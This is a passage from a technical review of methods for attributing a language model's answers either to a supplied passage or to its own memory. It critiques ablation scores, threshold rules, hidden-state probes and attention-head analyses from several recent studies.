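The first measure is less reliable. TracLLM did best on it in seven of nine comparisons, but the underlying values for Llama seem to rest on very few questions. All 18 Llama values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding, which would happen if the full document had produced a net gain of only eight correct answers.

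### Known segments and used segments

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful attributions when the model already knows what the passage contains. The shift in rankings is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They argue that a faithful ranking should stay the same, since a segment that contributes to the answer still contributes after the model has learned its content. But the segment's contribution, in the contributive sense, may have changed. The model may also give a different answer after fine-tuning, and a different answer can reasonably depend on different segments. The study has no control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, which would show how much rankings change for reasons other than knowledge of the facts.

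A more serious problem is that the source labels don't show what the model used when it answered. A segment counts as known if it comes from the training documents, but that doesn't show that the model relied on memory. The model also didn't necessarily read a segment in the document just because it was absent from training. It could have ignored any of the six segments, and the labels have no category for that.

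The selection of questions makes this likely. Source separation covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any document and the original model gets wrong. The fine-tuned model therefore needs none of the six segments, known or new. Removing a new segment should change its answer about as little as removing a known one, so we would expect near-chance results even from an accurate ablation score. Trinh and colleagues also say these questions and answers come from the training data. If the model learned the answers directly, it may not have needed to learn the segments' contents.

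The methods output scores, so the researchers had to write rules to convert them into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they set negative scores to 0 and label a segment as new if it has at least one sixth of the remaining total. Under this rule, a perfect attribution can get an accuracy of only 0.67. Suppose the model relied on only one of the three new segments, and the attribution correctly gives that segment the entire total. The rule labels the other five segments as known, but two of them are new, so the method gets four out of six right.

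For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule first divides each positive score *s*ᵢ by the highest, to give *r*ᵢ. With *p*₀ for how well the model can produce the answer without a document, a segment counts as new if

*r*ᵢ ≥ *p*₀(1 − *r*ᵢ)

When *p*₀ is 1, this means at least half of the highest score. The highest-scoring segment counts as new if its score is positive, even if removing it barely affects the answer. Dividing by the highest score discards the overall size of the effects, which was the only sign that fine-tuning had made the document unnecessary. Both rules also treat a low score as evidence that the model knew the content, but it could equally mean that the segment was irrelevant.

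For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Trinh and colleagues also plotted curves that cover every possible threshold. The area under such a curve is the probability that a randomly chosen new segment scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. The area was close to 0.5 for all four methods, so no threshold on these scores separates the two groups.

However, the curves still depend on the labels. They show that the scores don't reveal which documents a segment came from, but not whether the scores reveal which segments the model used. The curves also use only one number per segment. Comparing the answer's probability with and without the whole document, or before and after fine-tuning, would provide more information.

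The experiment could supply the removable memory that Shapley values need. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing the added weights removes the newly learned facts. The six segments and the added weights make seven players, which gives 128 combinations, few enough to run them all. The Shapley value of the added weights would still include the effects of anything else they changed, such as familiarity with the question format, but the values would distinguish redundant segments from irrelevant ones.

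### Comparing the output with and without the source

An older method begins by checking whether the model needs the document at all. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, studied BART models trained to summarise news. For every token of a summary, they compared the full model's probabilities with those of two models that saw only the summary so far. One was the original BART and the other was the trained summariser without its article. The distance between two sets of probabilities was

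*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σᵥ |*p*ᵥ − *q*ᵥ|

which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with nothing in common.

On XSum, a set of BBC articles, 69.6% of tokens depended on the article, meaning both distances were above 0.5. For 17.6%, both distances were below 0.5, so the models could make nearly the same prediction without the article. Xu and Durrett then applied attribution methods only to the tokens that depended on the article.

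One of Xu and Durrett's examples shows why this order is sensible. A summary mentions "Labour's Sadiq Khan". After "Sadiq", BART without the article gives "Khan" a probability of 0.99, and so does the full model. The article also contains "Khan", so text and memory agree. When they ran an ablation method on this token, the top-ranked word was "Jeremy", but masking that word left the probability at 0.99. The method always ranks some word first, even when no word matters, so a reader who saw only the highlighted word could not tell whether it affected the prediction.

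By contrast, the probability of "Cameron" after "David" was 0.01 without the article and 0.99 with it. Ablation ranked the word "minister", from "prime minister", highest. With only that word from the article, the model gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.90.

This check partly clarifies what a low score means. If the model can't produce the answer without the document, a low score means that the sentence was irrelevant or that another sentence contains the same information. If it can, a low score doesn't show whether the model used the sentence. Xu and Durrett acknowledge that the full model might work differently inside even when a model without the article gives the same prediction. Their comparison therefore shows that memory was enough to produce "Khan", but not whether the summariser used it.

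### Reading the source from hidden states

Another approach looks for signs of the source in the model's internal activity. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to do this for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They avoided conflicts between passage and memory by creating examples where only one source was available.

The researchers take names from Wikipedia passages and test whether the target model knows each one by prompting for it in three ways: with an unfinished dialogue, with a question, and with the passage cut off just before the name. They count a name as known if any of the prompts produces it. They then remove every mention of a known name from its passage, so the model has to recall it. They leave an unknown name in the passage for the model to read, and remove a different name to make the two kinds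 of text more alike. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence that calls for the name. This procedure produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

The main probe takes the model's hidden state *h*_ℓ, a long list of numbers, from every layer ℓ as the model produces the first token of its answer. It learns a weight α_ℓ for each layer, along with a set of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

*p*(memory) = σ(*w* · Σ_ℓ α_ℓ *h*_ℓ + *b*)

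where σ converts any number to a probability. On examples from articles it hadn't seen, its F1 score averaged over the two sources was 0.91 to 0.92. Using the hidden state at the last token of the name instead raised this to between 0.94 and 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording gives away some of the labels, though much less than the hidden states do.

The researchers then tried the probe on other question sets without retraining it:

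| What the model knows and sees | Correct source | Probe's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer, stated in the passage (SQuAD) | Passage | Passage in 92% to 99.6% of cases |
| Question without a passage (WebQuestions) | Memory | Memory in 95.5% to 99.6% |
| Known answer, irrelevant passage | Memory | Memory in 92% |
| Known answer, which also appears in an unrelated passage | Memory | Memory in 72.4% (Llama) |
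| Known answer, stated in the passage | Unknown | Passage in 87.1% |

The first two results would be weak evidence alone, because a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would be right every time. The third result rules out that explanation. In the fourth test, the answer appears word for word in a text that shouldn't help, and accuracy drops considerably. In the training examples, the answer was in the passage exactly when the correct label was "passage", so the probe seems to have learned partly to detect a repeated word. A more complex probe relied more heavily on the repetition, and its accuracy fell to 54.1%.

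In the last row, the passage repeats what the model knows. Brink and colleagues read this result as showing that models overwhelmingly draw on the passage when both sources are available. The answer always appears in these passages, so part of the 87.1% may come from the repeated word. But a repeated word in an unrelated passage led to the label "passage" only 27.6% of the time, so the probe must also respond to something else in a relevant passage. We don't know whether that is the model's reliance on the passage, because there is no independent label to check it against. A stronger test would be to change the hidden state along the direction the probe uses and see whether the model switches source.

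The probe also did fairly well when passage and memory conflicted. Its F1 score was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe other researchers had trained on conflicts. It did worse than that probe on questions put to Qwen about companies and their products (0.63 against 0.76), a subject almost absent from its training data.

Each model needs its own probe, and an update to the model can require new training data. A model that fails three prompts may still remember the name. The method also suits short factual answers better than long text without a clear name to examine. Its main limit is that it gives one probability for the whole answer, so it may show that the model probably used the passage, but not which sentence it used.

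### Attention heads and a possible highlight

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution method to sort attention heads by function. In-context heads follow instructions and retrieve information from the prompt, while parametric heads hold knowledge about people, places and other entities. Switching off the in-context heads made answers from passages worse, and switching off the parametric heads made answers from memory worse. Switching off the parametric heads is therefore a crude way to remove a model's memory, though it would affect all the model's stored knowledge and not only the fact in question.

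Kahardipraja and colleagues also trained a probe that combines the outputs of retrieval heads, the in-context heads that copy text, to classify an answer's source. When they forced these heads to attend to a phrase planted in a biography, the models tended to output that phrase. The heads' ordinary attention weights could therefore be used to highlight text in the passage, and the probe could indicate when to show the highlight. Unlike MechLight, this method uses heads chosen in advance, so it can run when the passage and the model's memory give the same answer.

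Checking the probe's result is still an unsolved problem when the passage repeats what the model knows. The probe was trained on passages that contradict the model's memory. Brink and colleagues object that such training confuses an answer's source with the way a model resolves a conflict. They also cite evidence that signals from memory and from the passage are present at the same time and travel through largely separate heads. If both signals favour "Ankara", the answer may have two sources, in which case a label that allows only one would be wrong.

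*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) highlights sentences by removing each one and measuring how much the model's output probabilities change. It then looks for the attention heads and layers whose outputs change most when the highest-scoring sentence is missing. Because the highlights come from deletion, they have the same weakness as ablation when the model already knows the fact.

Users can also edit the passage. Replacing "Ankara" with "Istanbul" and running the model again shows whether it follows the passage when the passage contradicts what it learned in training. The test doesn't show what the model did with the original passage, and the result may depend on details of the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on false statements about capitals and other facts. Rephrasing the question alone could change how often a model answered from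 memory by up to 80 percentage points.
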